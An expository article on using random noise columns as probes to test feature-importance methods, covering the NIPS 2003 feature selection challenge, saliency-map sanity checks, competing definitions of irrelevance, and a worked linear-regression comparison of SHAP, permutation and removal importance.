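# Random Probe Features as a Test of Feature-Importance Methods

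## What a random probe is and where the practice came from

A random probe is a column of noise that an analyst adds to a dataset before training a model on it. The noise can be random numbers, coin flips or the shuffled values of a real column, as long as it carries no information about the outcome the model predicts. After training, the analyst scores every column for importance and checks how the probe ranks. The analyst knows that the probe doesn't matter, whereas nobody knows for certain which of the real columns do.

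In *Beware Default Random Forest Importances*, Parr, Turgutlu and colleagues (2018) describe a problem they came across while preparing teaching material. They took New York apartment rental listings with columns for bathrooms, bedrooms, price, longitude and latitude, and added a column of random numbers. They then trained a random forest (a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees) to predict whether a listing would draw low, medium or high interest. In their software's default importance chart, the random column ranked above both bedrooms and bathrooms. A second forest, which predicted rent, showed that a sensible rank for the random column did not guarantee sensible ranks for the others. The random column came last, as it should, but bathrooms came first, ahead of location, which they also found hard to believe.

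A feature is one column of inputs, such as the number of bedrooms. A model is a rule that turns the features of a new case into a prediction. A computer fits the rule to a set of examples called the training data. Held-out data are examples the analyst keeps back to test the model on new cases. A model overfits when it matches accidents of the training data that do not recur elsewhere. In scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, a random forest trained on the Titanic's passengers gets 100% of its training cases right and 81.4% of the held-out ones. An importance method scores each feature by how much it matters, either to a particular model or to the outcome itself.

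Feature-importance methods fall into several families, which later sections cover in turn. Impurity importance, the default in the rental example, applies to trees. It adds up how much training error or the mixture of classes drops each time a tree splits the data on a feature. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values and records how much the fitted model's error rises. Removal importance deletes the feature, retrains the model and compares the two errors. Shapley-based methods, of which SHAP is the best known, average what a feature adds to the model's output over all subsets of the other features, usually for one prediction at a time. Gradient-based methods, common for neural networks, measure how steeply the output changes when an input changes slightly.

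A probe can score high for at least three reasons. The method may be faulty and assign high importance to a column that the model hardly relies on. The model may have overfitted, so that it does rely on the noise and the high score is correct. Or the method may measure something other than what the analyst wanted to know, such as how much a column helped in fitting the training data rather than how much it helps on new cases.

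The rental example points towards the first or the third. Parr and colleagues scored the same forests again with permutation importance, and the random column dropped to last place in both. Because the forests had not changed, the model alone cannot explain the probe's high rank under the default scores. With removal importance, the column's score was negative, which means that the forests did better without it. But switching from the default scores to permutation importance changed the rows used for scoring as well as the method. The default scores come from the rows on which each tree was trained, while the permutation scores came from rows that the tree had not seen. The sections on those methods take up the question of which change lowered the probe's rank.

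### Two uses of a probe

One use of a random probe is as a cut-off. The analyst discards every real feature that scores below the probe, because anything less important than noise is, as Parr and colleagues put it in an aside, "junk and should be tossed out". *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gives three aims for discarding features: better predictions, faster and cheaper predictors, and a better understanding of the process that generated the data. A bad cut-off is easier to catch when the aim is better predictions than when it is understanding. Held-out error rises if the cut-off removes a feature that the predictions needed, but it may not change if the cut-off removes a real cause whose information another column duplicates. The analyst would then misunderstand the process.

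The other use of a random probe is as a negative control. In a laboratory, a negative control is a sample for which the correct result is known to be "no effect", such as a blank run through the same instrument as the specimens. Here the probe is the blank and the importance method is the instrument. A high score for the probe is a reason to check the method, or the model underneath it, before trusting the chart's score for bedrooms.

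An analyst who uses the cut-off trusts the method to show which features matter, whereas a control uses what the analyst already knows about one feature to test the method. The two uses can lead to conflicting conclusions from the same chart. In the rental classifier, the cut-off rule would have deleted bedrooms and bathrooms. Parr and colleagues instead rejected the default method because of what they knew about apartments. An analyst with 10,000 unlabelled laboratory measurements would have had no such knowledge.

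### The NIPS 2003 feature selection challenge

The largest early trial of probes was a competition at the 2003 workshops of NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers, Guyon, Gunn and colleagues, report the outcome in *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*. They prepared five two-class classification datasets and added many probes to each, drawn from distributions resembling those of the real features. They kept the identity of the datasets and features secret, so entrants could not tell which features were fake.

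| Dataset | Domain | Features | Share of probes | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcene | Mass spectrometry | 10,000 | 30% | 100 |
| Dexter | Text classification | 20,000 | 50% | 300 |
| Dorothea | Drug discovery | 100,000 | 50% | 800 |
| Gisette | Digit recognition | 5,000 | 30% (perhaps 50%) | 6,000 |
| Madelon | Artificial | 500 | 96% | 2,000 |

Madelon differed from the other datasets. The UCI Machine Learning Repository (2008) lists 20 real features and 480 probes for it, and the organisers built it so that no feature was informative by itself. The share of probes in Gisette is uncertain. The organisers' paper gives 30%, but the UCI Machine Learning Repository lists 2,500 real features and 2,500 probes, or half. The results support the repository's figure. One entry used 96.8% of the features on average, and 56.7% of the features it used were probes. If probes made up only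 30% of Gisette, that second figure could have reached only about 53%, even if every feature the entry left out had been real.

The contest opened on September 8, 2003 and ran for 13 weeks. It drew 78 research groups, who made 1,863 entries on a validation set and received immediate feedback. To qualify for the final ranking on December 1, groups had to submit predictions for all five test sets and a list of the features they had used, and 20 did so. A second round followed a week later, after the organisers released the validation labels as extra training data.

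The organisers scored entries in pairs. An entry won if its balanced error rate, the average of the error rates in the two classes, was significantly lower than the other's. If neither was significantly lower, the entry with fewer features won, provided that the relative difference was more than 5%. Otherwise, the fraction of probes among the selected features decided the winner. Because probes were only the second tie-breaker, entrants who wanted to win had little reason to identify them for their own sake.

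Here are some of the entries from December 1:

| Entry | Balanced error | Share of features used | Probes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neal and Zhang (winner) | 6.84% | 80.3% | 47.8% |
| Neal, small | 8.20% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Neal, large | 8.21% | 60.3% | 28.5% |
| Neal, nearly all features | 8.43% | 96.8% | 56.7% |
| Torkkola and Tuv | 9.07% | 22.5% | 17.5% |
| Chen, small | 10.38% | 6.2% | 6.1% |

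The winners, Radford Neal and Jianguo Zhang, had the lowest error, but nearly half of the features they selected were probes. Picking features at random would have given a similar share, since probes made up a little over half of the columns in the average dataset. Neal's own entry, which used few features, included almost no probes but had a higher error.

The winners' result doesn't show that the noise helped. For some datasets they ran principal component analysis, which compresses thousands of columns into a few hundred weighted combinations without using the labels. Every original column goes into these combinations, so presumably all of them, including the probes, counted as used. The winners also used a second kind of model, Dirichlet diffusion trees, which may account for part of their lead. Neal's small and large entries give a cleaner comparison. Their errors were practically the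 same (8.20% and 8.21%), although the large entry had ten times the proportion of probes. In the second round, with more labels to train on, the small entry closed about half of its gap to the winner (7.13% against 6.48%).

A model can therefore predict well even when many of its inputs are noise. Guyon and colleagues concluded that eliminating meaningless features "is not critical" for good classification, though they added that some entry using a small fraction of the features always came close to the best. This is partly because of how the strong entries were built. Neal's networks had a prior (a built-in assumption about likely weights) that let them learn which inputs were relevant, and other top entries averaged many models or penalised complexity heavily. A probe can be an input to such a model and have almost no influence on its output. An importance score is supposed to show this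 lack of influence, which a list of selected features cannot do.

Noise columns affect some models more than others. In a simulation described in *Effect of Irrelevant Features*, neural networks and support vector machines (classifiers that look for a wide boundary between classes) came closest to the best possible error without noise columns, but were among the worst with them. Random forests were mediocre throughout and barely affected. But noise can reduce a forest's accuracy too. DataScience+'s *Random forest variable importance in R*, an undated post by an AI author with no human editing, describes a forest that predicts the energy use of 2,583 Chicago buildings. Adding four noise columns to the five real ones reduced the share of variance that the forest explained on rows left out of each tree's training from 35.3% to 26.6%. Four noise columns out of nine is a high proportion, though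 lower than Madelon's.

The organisers surveyed the methods of 19 leading groups in the competition, and only one had added random probes of its own to track how many false features it was selecting. That year, Stoppiglia and colleagues published a selection procedure based on the same idea.

### Tests that are easy to mistake for a probe test

Other tests of importance methods also use randomness and have confusingly similar names. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed randomization tests for saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels that mattered to an image classifier. Their weight-randomization test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the map at each stage, without adding anything to the data. A map that stays the same throughout cannot reflect what the network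 learned. Plain gradients and GradCAM, a coarser map taken from a late layer of the network, changed as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed.

Their second test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, by which point its accuracy on held-out images is no better than guessing. This test is closer to a random probe than the first because it makes features irrelevant, but it does this to every feature, while a probe is a single irrelevant feature among relevant ones. The researchers also check whether the map differs from the original map, rather than how high a known noise feature ranks.

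The difference matters in practice, because a method can do well on weight randomization by being erratic. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, by Binder, Weber and colleagues, showed that maps of pure random noise get excellent scores on it, since two unrelated noise maps look nothing alike. A method that assigned scores at random would do badly on a probe test, because the probe would outrank half of the real features on average. The paper also found that Guided Backpropagation, which fails the weight randomization test, beat plain gradients at picking out regions whose blurring lowers the network's confidence. The test result also depends on the task, as Guided Backpropagation passes on the custom tasks in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021).

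A random ranking differs from a random probe because it serves as a baseline without adding a fake feature to the data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used one in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to test whether importance methods find the pixels that matter better than random selection does. For each method, they blanked out the pixels it ranked highest in every image, retrained a network from scratch on the altered images and measured its accuracy. The better the ranking, the more accuracy should fall. They did the same with pixels chosen at random. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the network still reached 63.53% accuracy with 90% of each image's pixels removed at random, compared with 76.68% on intact images. Accuracy fell less when they removed the pixels chosen by plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation,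 so all three methods did worse than random selection. Two methods that average squared or variance-based scores over noisy copies of the image did far better.

Current advice on reporting includes these tests but not probes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, July 2026) proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that explain individual predictions. The eighth item is to report the result of at least one weight- or label-randomization check, and the ninth lists the retraining benchmark as one acceptable measure of whether the scores reflect the model. No item mentions random probe features. This is a little surprising, since one of the paper's two worked examples is a credit-risk model with 14 columns of tabular data, where adding a column of noise would require one more training run. The closest thing to a probe in the paper's survey is a protocol for text classifiers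 in which researchers plant a telltale word instead of noise, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the method ranks it near the top.

The survey also includes the "dummy" axiom, which requires a score of exactly zero for any feature that adds nothing to any combination of the other features. In the attribution methods that Sarpong and Commey cover, the axiom concerns what a feature adds to the fitted model's output. A forest that has split on a column of random numbers depends on that column, so the axiom allows the probe a nonzero score.

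## What score an irrelevant feature should receive

Whether a column of random numbers is irrelevant depends on whether the question is about the fitted model or the outcome. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes five meanings of "irrelevant" and calls a feature null if it is irrelevant in the sense the analyst has chosen.

| Meaning | The feature is null when | What it describes |
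|---|---|---|
| Functional | changing the feature never changes the model's output | one model |
| Marginal | the feature and the outcome are statistically independent | the data |
| Conditional | the feature and the outcome are independent once all the other features are known | the data |
| Risk-based | the lowest achievable error is the same with and without the feature | the data, for a given class of models and measure of error |
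| Causal | intervening to change the feature would not change the distribution of the outcome | the process that generates the data |

A feature is functionally null only if some function of the other features gives the same output as the model for every possible input. Weaker local definitions require only that the output be flat in the feature around one input. A model's output can be flat in a feature at one input and steep in it at another, which matters for gradient-based methods.

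Raskutti and colleagues give small examples in which the meanings conflict. In one, two fair coins are tossed and the outcome is 1 when they land differently. Each coin is marginally null because it is useless alone for guessing the outcome, but neither is conditionally null because together they determine it. In another, X changes M and M changes the outcome. X is conditionally null once M is in the dataset, but intervening on X would still change the outcome. The risk-based meaning also depends on the class of models. If the outcome is the square of one column and a second column already holds that square, the second column is conditionally null because the first determines it. But a linear model cannot compute the square itself, so its lowest achievable error rises when the second column is removed.

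An independent probe avoids all of these conflicts because it is independent of the outcome and the other features taken together. This is a stronger condition than being independent of each of them separately. Each coin, for example, is independent of the other coin and of the outcome, but it still matters. The probe is therefore both marginally and conditionally null. It is risk-null for any ordinary class of models, because a rule that uses the probe does no better on average than the same rule with the probe fixed at its most favourable value. It is also causally null, because changing its random values does not affect anyone's rent.

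A fitted model may still depend on the probe, so the probe may not be irrelevant in the functional sense. Raskutti and colleagues included twelve independent noise columns in their simulations that were null in every sense, but they applied most methods to the true function that generated the outcomes rather than to a fitted model, which is all an analyst with real data has.

### Describing the model and describing the data

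The probe's score should reflect how the fitted model uses it if the analyst wants to describe the model, and should be zero if the analyst wants to describe the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither aim is right in general, and support this with one experiment for each.

In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict default, and ranked each applicant's features by two kinds of Shapley value. Both kinds hold some features at the applicant's values and average the model's output over the rest. The interventional kind fills in the remaining features without regard to the fixed ones. The conditional kind, which they call observational, fills them in with values that tend to occur alongside the fixed ones. Chen and colleagues set each applicant's top-ranked features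 to the average, one at a time up to ten. The predicted risk of default fell much further under the interventional ranking, because interventional values credit only features the model uses. If the model had used a random probe, a refused applicant would have had good reason to want the probe included in the ranking.

For the second experiment, they took real gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero and tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Here the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes. A biologist choosing genes for further tests has little use for knowing which gene the lasso picked from a correlated group, and even less for knowing that it picked a column of noise.

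Researchers have long disagreed about which of these two kinds of Shapley value to use. Sarpong and Commey describe one group that recommends the interventional kind for almost all purposes and another that recommends the conditional kind for risk management. The dispute matters less for an independent probe. When features are independent, fixing some of them doesn't change the distribution of the others, so the two kinds agree. Both then describe the model and give the probe credit if the model uses it.

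A feature's importance in a model can differ from its importance in the data even when the model predicts the outcome perfectly. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, required the two to be equal for every feature in a perfect model. They proved that SHAP's defining properties are compatible with this only in the degenerate case where every feature scores zero. Their proof relies on duplicated information, such as height in centimetres and again in inches. A perfect model may use only one of the columns, though both are equally informative in the data. The independent probe shows a different gap, which comes from having too little data and closes as the model improves.

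Papers also disagree about how much the fitted model should matter. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines a feature's importance for one model fixed in advance, whatever its quality, so a probe's score is a fact about that model. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) treats the model as a stand-in for the process that generated the data. Importance is then a property of that process, and any score a probe receives because the fitted model uses noise is an estimation error of known size.

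### A worked example

A small linear regression shows how much the answers can differ. The outcome is y = x + noise, where x is a real feature and the noise has variance 1. The probe z is independent of x, and both are standard normal (mean 0, variance 1). An analyst fits a linear model to n = 100 rows and gets the prediction x + 0.1z.

The coefficient of 0.1 is not unusual. Its standard error, the typical distance between a fitted coefficient and the true one, is the noise's standard deviation divided by the square root of n, or 1/10, so about a third of all probes would get a coefficient at least this far from zero. An analyst who ran the usual significance test would not conclude that z matters. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) shows that, under the same assumptions, a test of this kind can also check whether the best linear model relies on a feature at all, but importance charts usually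 come without one.

Chen and colleagues explain that in a linear model, a feature's SHAP value in one row is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. A standard normal variable is on average √(2/π), or about 0.80, away from its mean, so the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.80 for x and 0.08 for the probe.

The other scores compare squared errors. The table below gives the model's mean squared error, assuming that the training sample is typical (x and z are uncorrelated in it, and the noise has a mean square of exactly 1).

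| Rows used for scoring | Probe left in place | Probe shuffled | Model retrained without the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Held-out data (expected) | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

In the training data, the probe was slightly correlated with the noise by chance, so using it lowered the model's error from 1.00 to 0.99. Shuffling the probe destroys this correlation but leaves the coefficient in place, so the model adds random variance of 0.1² = 0.01 to its predictions. The error rises to 1.01, giving a permutation importance of 0.02, half from the lost fit and half from the added variance.

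On held-out data, there is no match for shuffling to destroy. The probe adds 0.01 to the error both before and after shuffling, so its expected permutation importance is 0. Its removal importance is −0.01, because retraining without the probe also removes its coefficient, which lowers the error from 1.01 to 1.00.

Shuffling x replaces each row's value with another row's, so the prediction is off by the difference between two independent standard normal values. That difference has variance 2, so the permutation importance of x is 2. Retraining without x leaves its variation unexplained, which raises the error by 1. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the best possible predictor under squared error. Replacing a feature with a fresh draw that fits the other features raises the error exactly twice as much as removing the feature. Shuffling produces such a draw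 when the features are independent.

| Score | Probe | x |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Permutation importance, training data | 0.02 | 2 |
| Permutation importance, held-out data (expected) | 0 | 2 |
| Removal importance, held-out data (expected) | −0.01 | 1 |

All four of the probe's scores are correct. SHAP measures how much the model's output changes with the probe, and the output does change. Permutation importance on training data measures how much the probe helps the model on rows it has already seen. Permutation importance on held-out data measures whether the probe helps on new rows, and removal importance measures whether leaving the probe out would have been better. *All Models are Wrong* calls removal importance reliance of the algorithm, because it compares two fitted models and doesn't measure how much either one relies on the feature.

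A model can rely heavily on the probe even when the probe's expected permutation importance on held-out data is 0. If the probe's coefficient were 10 instead of 0.1, the model's held-out error would be about 101, almost all of it caused by the probe. Shuffling the probe would leave the error at 101 on average, so its expected permutation importance would still be 0. Its mean absolute SHAP value would be 8, and its removal importance −100. *All Models are Wrong* defines permutation importance as a ratio of errors and takes a ratio of 1 to mean no reliance, but only in the sense that scrambling the feature leaves the model's error unchanged.

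The probe's held-out score is also zero only on average. With 100 held-out rows, its permutation importance would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.02, even after averaging over every possible shuffle. That is as large as its score on the training data. A single small positive score on held-out data is therefore weak evidence that a feature is relevant.

### How the probe's share depends on the units

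The probe accounts for 9% of the total importance by mean absolute SHAP (0.08 out of 0.88) but 1% by permutation importance on the training data (0.02 out of 2.02). The model and the rows are the same in both cases; only the units differ. SHAP values are in units of the model's output, so they are proportional to the coefficient. Permutation importance is measured here in squared error, so it is proportional to the coefficient squared, and a ratio of 1 to 10 becomes 1 to 100.

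The same difference determines how fast the probe's score shrinks with more data. The probe's coefficient is typically about one standard error, which shrinks as 1/√n, so scores in output units shrink as 1/√n and squared-error scores shrink as 1/n. With 10,000 rows instead of 100, a coefficient of one standard error would be 0.01. The probe's share would fall from 9% to 1% by SHAP and from 1% to 0.01% by training permutation importance, while the scores for x would not change. These rates hold for a linear regression with a fixed number of columns, but may not hold for a forest whose trees keep splitting until they fit every training row.

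Many probes together can receive a large share of SHAP importance while adding little to the model's error. If the model had ten probes, each with a coefficient of 0.1, their mean absolute SHAP values would add up to 0.80, the same as for x, so noise would make up half of the chart's total. The ten would have only 9% of permutation importance on the training data, and they would raise the held-out error only from 1.0 to about 1.1. An analyst who sees a large share of SHAP importance on noise columns should therefore check the held-out error before deciding that the model is badly overfitted. Ranks are less sensitive to units, and in this example x comes first by every measure.

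### Guarantees of a zero score

Several importance methods have been proven to give some kind of irrelevant feature a score of zero. The proofs make different assumptions about the feature, and most do not cover a probe that the model uses.

In game theory, the Shapley value's dummy axiom gives zero to any player who adds nothing to any group. To apply it to a model, an analyst has to define what a group of features is worth. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that the axiom then guarantees zero only for features that add nothing to that worth. They propose stating it for the model itself, so that any feature the model never reads must score zero. Conditional Shapley values violate this version. In their example, the model's output is the square of one feature, and a second feature is unused. Nearly all rows have small values, but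 one rare row has a 5 in both columns. The output there is 25, against an average of about 2.5. Knowing that the unused feature is 5 is enough to identify the rare row, and therefore the output, so the unused feature gets half of the difference, 11.25.

An independent probe carries no such information about the other columns, but it can still get undeserved credit if the analyst estimates the conditional averages crudely. Sundararajan and Najmi consider averaging over the training rows that match the fixed values exactly. In a column of random decimals every value is unique, so knowing any one value picks out a single row, and all features get equal scores. If the model in the worked example predicted x and ignored the probe, this procedure would still give the probe half of the credit, a mean absolute score of 0.40. Including near matches reduces the problem, but they found no clear rule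 for how close a match must be. The problem also appeared in real data. They fitted a lasso to records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used three of the ten features. The conditional method gave nonzero scores to the other seven, while a method that fills in missing features from a fixed reference input gave all seven a score of zero.

Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks, has a matching guarantee. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) average the slope of the output with respect to each feature along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input. They then multiply this average by the change in that feature. If the output doesn't depend on a feature, its slope is zero everywhere, so its score is zero. In the linear example, the slope for the probe is always 0.1. With a baseline of zero, each row's score is 0.1z,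 the same as its SHAP value.

Under these guarantees, a feature that the model ignores must score zero, but a feature can also score zero when the model uses it. As Raskutti and colleagues note, positive and negative slopes along the line can cancel, and so can a feature's positive and negative contributions to different groups in some versions of the Shapley value.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose a "minimal axiom" that requires a feature's importance to be zero if, and only if, the feature is conditionally independent of the outcome given all the other features. They prove that permutation importance and removal importance satisfy it under standard assumptions about the noise. The conditional Shapley value for a whole dataset does not, because it assigns importance to a useless feature that is correlated with a useful one. In theory, even this method correctly gives an independent probe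 a score of zero, but that case is rare. So a method can pass a test with independent probes and still fail on irrelevant features that are correlated with useful ones.

A feature whose theoretical importance is zero can still receive a nonzero score in practice. The minimal axiom concerns the importance that a method would find with the true distribution and the best possible predictor. Reyero Lobo and colleagues state that it gives no guarantee for finite samples, and they know of no fully valid significance test for permutation importance. The probe's scores of 0.02 on training data and −0.01 under removal are both compatible with the axiom.

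### Why one axiom may not be enough

The worked example gives a reason to doubt that every analyst should demand, as a minimum, a zero score for conditionally independent features. Besides the guarantee for unused features, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan require that if an input and the baseline differ in only one feature, and the model's predictions for them differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. For a row with x = 0 and z = 1 and a baseline with both at zero, the predictions are 0.1 and 0, so the probe, z, must get a nonzero score. As long as the model's coefficient on the probe is 0.1, an analyst who wants the probe to score zero because the probe is irrelevant in the data cannot also meet this requirement.

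The objection also applies to real features. In the chain where X changes M and M changes the outcome, the minimal axiom gives X a score of zero once the dataset includes M. That score is sensible for choosing a predictor's inputs, but misleading for someone deciding whether to intervene on X. The axiom can also miss a feature that affects only the spread of the outcome. Such a feature is not conditionally independent of the outcome, but it doesn't help a model predict averages. Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume there are no such features, and reply that such a model could not have revealed them anyway.

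Chen and colleagues make the opposite complaint about the dummy axiom. In the leukaemia experiment, giving no credit to genes that the lasso left out would have hidden true causes. Raskutti and colleagues decline to name a universally correct definition. Reyero Lobo and colleagues do not expect one index to suit every use, and claim only that all indices should give zero to the same features.

The objection seems right, but it does little to weaken the case for using independent probes. The competing definitions of relevance in the data give different results for duplicated columns, chains and interactions, but an independent probe is irrelevant under all of them. The analyst only has to decide whether the score should describe the data or the model.

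### Separating a fault in the method from overfitting

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan turned to axioms in the first place because every empirical test they could think of failed to separate a badly behaved model from a badly behaved attribution method. A random probe makes this easier, because the analyst can build a model that is known not to use it. The probe is then irrelevant to the model as well as in the data, and a nonzero score has no defence under either standard. A short diagnostic follows from this:

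1. Change the probe's values over their whole range, leave the other columns alone, and see whether any predictions change. If none do, the model ignores the probe, and a nonzero score for it is the method's fault.
2. If some predictions change, train a second model without the probe. Wrap it in a function that accepts the probe as an input and discards it, then run the importance method on the wrapped model. A clearly nonzero score again points to the method, or to the way the software estimates it.
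3. If the method passes, compare the held-out errors of the two models, preferably over several probes and random seeds. If the model with the probe does worse, it has overfitted. If the errors are about the same, the model uses the probe but not to any great cost.
4. Check which rows and units the score uses. A high score on training data, or a large share of SHAP importance, may be a correct answer to a question the analyst didn't mean to ask.

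In the linear example, interventional SHAP and permutation importance both give the wrapped model's probe a score of exactly zero, so they pass the second step. The conditional Shapley value estimated from exact matches is 0.40 for the probe, so it fails. In the third step, the error is 1.01 with the probe and 1.00 without it, which is slight overfitting.

The second step doesn't suit every method. Removal importance retrains the model, so it cannot score a wrapped model. Impurity importance automatically gives zero to any column the forest never splits on, so the default scores in the rental example would have passed this test no matter how inaccurate they were for the columns the forest does use.

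In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) ran a more elaborate test of this type on neural networks that rate reviews. One part of each network selects some of the words, and another part predicts the rating from those words alone. A discarded word could still matter by influencing which other words the network selects, so they kept only the reviews for which the network, given just the words it had selected, selected all of them again. They proved that the discarded words in these reviews contribute nothing. They also required each review to have at least one selected word whose removal greatly changed the prediction. The methods they tested (LIME, SHAP and L2X) sometimes ranked a word with no contribution as the most important.

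Even here, a method can fail the test without being faulty. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a rule that returns 0.7 if a review contains "nice", and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". For a review with both words, only "nice" determines the output. The Shapley value nevertheless gives "good" 0.3 and "nice" 0.4, because its calculation includes what the rule would have returned without "nice". In the first step of the diagnostic, the analyst therefore varies the probe across many rows, with different values in the other columns, before concluding that the model ignores it.

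A method that passes the diagnostic may still give the wrong amount of credit to a probe that the model uses. If the model is a sum of separate terms, the analyst can check this too. In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) used the terms of such models as the correct answers and found that an explanation can be accurate overall while giving individual features the wrong credit. For the model x + 0.1z, a method that describes the model should give the probe z a credit of 0.1z in every row, up to a constant.

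## How probes are made and how their rank is read

A random probe is a fair benchmark only if the importance method treats it like an irrelevant real feature. This depends on the kind of noise, the number of probes, how often the analyst redraws them and the rule for comparing scores. These choices can determine whether an analyst discards six features or none.

### Choosing the noise

The choice of probes can change how many features are dropped. Feature-engine's *ProbeFeatureSelection* documents a Python tool that adds probes to a dataset and drops the features that score below them. Its worked example uses 30 measurements for each of 569 breast cancer diagnoses and scores them by a random forest's default importances. The tool dropped six features with one Gaussian probe (a column of draws from a normal distribution) and none with three probes of different kinds.

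| Probe in the second run | Importance |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.0038 |
| Uniform (random decimals between 0 and 1) | 0.0024 |
| Binary (coin flips) | 0.0004 |
| Average of the three | 0.0022 |

All three probes are equally irrelevant, but the Gaussian probe scored more than ten times as high as the binary (coin-flip) probe. Trees favour columns with many distinct values, and the next section explains why. The tool keeps every feature that scores above the probes' average, so the binary probe's low score lowered the threshold.

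The gap between the Gaussian and uniform probes must be due to chance. A tree splits rows by whether a value lies above or below a threshold, so only the order of the values matters, and both probes put the rows in a random order. The six features that the tool dropped in the first run had scored between 0.0033 and 0.0037. With a single probe that scored as low as the uniform one, the tool would have dropped none of them.

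In a linear model, the scale of the probe matters too, because a feature's coefficient depends on its units. A distance in metres has a coefficient a thousand times smaller than the same distance in kilometres. An analyst therefore has to standardise the real features before comparing their coefficients with that of a standard normal probe.

Shuffling a real column's values among the rows gives a probe with the same scale, number of distinct values and share of zeros as the original. This matters most for sparse columns, such as the count of a word absent from 98% of documents, because their distributions are very different from Gaussian noise. Tuv, Borisov and colleagues (2009), in *Feature Selection with Ensembles, Artificial Variables, and Redundancy Elimination*, justify the approach on the grounds that any stable ranking method should score a relevant feature above an irrelevant one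 with the same distribution.

Shuffling a column also breaks its links with the other features. If several columns encode one category, such as one column per neighbourhood with a single 1 in each row, the analyst should shuffle them together. Otherwise some apartments will be in two neighbourhoods and others in none. *Statistical interpretation of machine learning-based feature importance scores for biomarker discovery* (Huynh-Thu, Saeys and colleagues, 2012) compares several procedures, one of which applies the same shuffle to all the columns treated as irrelevant. This preserves the correlations among those columns but not their correlations with the rest.

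In *When Features Beat Noise*, Sinha, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) ran their own selection method on five datasets with both Gaussian and shuffled probes. The number of selected features was the same on two datasets and differed by one on two more. On the fifth, credit card fraud, the method selected 6 features with Gaussian probes and 9 with shuffled ones. They conclude that the method is fairly insensitive to the choice of probe. That may be right, but they report only one run of each kind, and elsewhere in the paper the Gaussian version selects 5 and 7 features from the same fraud data.

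### Adding probes changes the model

Training a model with probes produces a different model from the one the analyst wants to learn about. Kursa and Rudnicki (2010), in *Feature Selection with the Boruta Package*, point out that a forest's importance scores are sensitive to unimportant columns, including the ones their own method adds. On Madelon, the artificial dataset from the NIPS 2003 challenge, the scores of the important features rose as their procedure removed noise columns, and one feature that had looked unimportant separated from the noise after the first round.

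Adding many probes can make a random forest less likely to consider a relevant feature at a split. The forest usually considers a random subset of the columns at each split, and the size of the subset is about the square root of the total number of columns. Suppose that 5 of 100 features are relevant. The forest considers 10 columns at each split, with a 58% chance that none of them is relevant. If the analyst adds a shuffled copy of every feature, the forest considers 14 of 200 columns, and the chance rises to 69%. Adding a single probe would hardly change the original 58%.

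Linear regression tolerates fewer probes. With 15 rows and 10 features, there are enough rows to add one probe, but adding 10 shuffled copies gives 20 columns, so the regression can fit the training data perfectly whatever the outcome values are.

One probe suits a negative control because it keeps the tested model close to the one people will use. A large set of probes gives a better cut-off, but the scores then belong to a noisier model, so the analyst should retrain without the probes before reporting any importances. Feature-engine can avoid this problem by training a separate model on each feature and each probe, so that no probe affects a real feature's score. However, single-feature models cannot detect interactions, so they would be useless on Madelon, where no feature is informative by itself.

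### Ranking a probe without adding one

Stoppiglia and colleagues (2003), in *Ranking a Random Feature for Variable and Feature Selection*, avoided changing the model by calculating where a probe would rank. They treat each column as a vector in a space with one dimension per observation. A feature is useful to a linear model if its vector points in nearly the same direction as the outcome's, or nearly the opposite direction. The squared cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures this, from 0 for a right angle to 1 for perfect alignment. For columns with a mean of zero, it equals the squared correlation.

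The ranking works as follows:

1. Choose the feature with the largest squared cosine with the outcome.
2. Subtract from the outcome, and from every remaining feature, the part that lies along the chosen feature.
3. Choose the best of the remaining features by the same measure, and continue.

A probe with independent normal entries points in a random direction. In d dimensions, its squared cosine with any fixed vector follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (d − 1)/2, whose mean is 1/d. This distribution gives the exact probability, P_n, that a random vector would do better than the nth-ranked feature. Each subtraction removes one dimension, so d falls by one at every step.

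The quantity for the cut-off is G_n, the probability that a probe would outrank at least one of the first n features. It starts at G_0 = 0 and follows the recursion

G_n = G_(n−1) + P_n(1 − G_(n−1)).

Either the probe has already outranked one of the first n − 1 features, or it has not and now beats the nth. The analyst chooses an acceptable risk, such as 10%, and keeps features for as long as G_n stays below it. (The summary in section 3.2 of the paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

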